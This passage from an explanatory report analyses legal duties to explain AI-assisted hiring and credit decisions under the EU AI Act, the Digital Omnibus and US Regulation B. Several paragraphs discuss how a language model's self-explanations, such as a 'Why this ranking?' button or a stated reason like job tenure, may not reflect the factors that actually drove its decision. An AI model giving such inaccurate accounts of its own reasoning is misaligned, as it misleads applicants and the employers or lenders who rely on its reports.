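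The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because of this restriction and because it covers only high-risk systems. This right could still matter a good deal to A, since a recruiter's involvement may leave her without the GDPR right.

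### Which parts of the AI Act apply now?

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus", formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of the companies that supply and use them.

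Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not mention it. Before the amendment, the Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave Article 86's starting date as 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's briefing *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Omnibus doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address. On a literal reading, Article 86 therefore already applies.

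An employer could reasonably argue that Article 86 won't cover hiring systems until December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify hiring systems as high-risk don't apply until then. The literal reading seems somewhat stronger, because the legislators could have postponed Article 86 and did not, but the question remains open. An employer that uses an assistant to help reject applicants today would be unwise to rely on the later date.

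### What the supplier has to tell the employer

Article 13 is among the postponed provisions. It requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and to provide instructions that cover its limits. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, these instructions must give the accuracy found in testing, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people.

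"AI can make mistakes" would fall well short of this requirement. But the requirement concerns the system's accuracy, and the article doesn't say whether a supplier must also test the accuracy of the system's explanations. It does require the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information that helps explain its output. A supplier that advertises a "Why this ranking?" button would presumably have to describe it there. Since the instructions must be correct and complete, it would be risky to call the button an explanation of the ranking without evidence that the stated reasons affect the order. This is also an interpretation of the text.

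These instructions go to the employer, so Article 13 doesn't give A an answer, though it could help the employer prepare one. Article 14 also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A warning on the recruiter's screen may contribute to that awareness, but it would not explain anything to A.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't clearly require them to record everything an employer would need to rerun a ranking. A's complaint may arrive months after the decision, when the supplier has already replaced the model. Testing the new model would then show little about the old ranking. An employer that expects to have to justify its rankings should keep the inputs and instructions, record the model version, and either secure continued access to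 that version or run the tests while it is still available.

### A refused loan in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers credit, not hiring, and applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. A lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Under the regulation, it is not enough to say that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score, and saying that an AI system declined her application is no more specific.

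The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But it may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness; the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

For systems that award points, the commentary describes acceptable ways to select the reasons. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark:

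shortfall on a factor = their average points on that factor − the applicant's points

The lender then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Factor | Average of those who just passed | Applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Age of car | 10 | 4 | 6 |

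A points-based scorecard can show clearly that debt is the main reason for refusing an applicant. A language model that reads the whole application and replies "decline" gives no points to compare. It may add that the applicant has spent only two years in her current job. But suppose reruns show that ten years in the job would hardly change how often the model refuses her, while lower debts would usually get her approved. A notice that gives her time in the job as the principal reason would then be wrong, even if she has been there only two years.

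A model's self-explanation could suggest a reason for the notice, but the lender would need evidence from outside the explanation that the reason counted in the decision. If the model only fills in a form and a fixed program adds up the points, the lender could take the reasons from the program's scores.

It is unsettled how the commentary applies to a model that makes the decision itself. Regulation B treats any method other than a statistically validated scoring system as "judgmental", which would probably include many uses of a language model. For judgmental systems, the commentary says that the reasons must relate to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision". That wording does not fit a decision that no person made, but the regulation itself makes no exception for automated decisions, so the poor fit doesn't mean that the applicant is owed no reasons.

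The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations. In a further circular in 2023, the CFPB said that lenders could not tick a reason on the regulation's sample form if it did not reflect the real one.

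Neither circular is current guidance. The CFPB (2025) withdrew many guidance documents, including the 2022 circular, effective 12 May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among them.

Lenders must still give reasons despite the withdrawal of the guidance. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that the agency recognises that guidance is generally non-binding and creates no substantive rights, and that the agency was reducing enforcement. A lender may therefore face less risk of federal action than in 2022, but applicants can still sue under the Act. Under the regulation's text, claiming that an algorithm is too complex is no better a defence than it was before.

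### Rules that require only a label

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which offer users something like a social relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is not one. The operator must also give users it knows are minors a reminder at least every three hours. An operator can comply without knowing why its model gave a particular answer.

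Ibrahim and colleagues cite SB 243 and a New York bill, S9051B, when discussing legislative interest in warning labels. The New York bill's title describes a ban on AI companions using features considered unsafe for minors, so its stated aim is to protect users from those features, not to give people reasons for decisions about them. Ibrahim and colleagues detected no effect from a banner identifying a chatbot as AI, but such a notice may still be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise believe she was talking to a person.

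The EU has a broader labelling rule, which the Omnibus did not delay. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, chatbot suppliers have had to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. If A asks the employer's recruitment chatbot why she was unsuccessful, one line at the top of the window could satisfy that rule. The employer must still give her the explanation if the GDPR right or Article 86 covers the decision.
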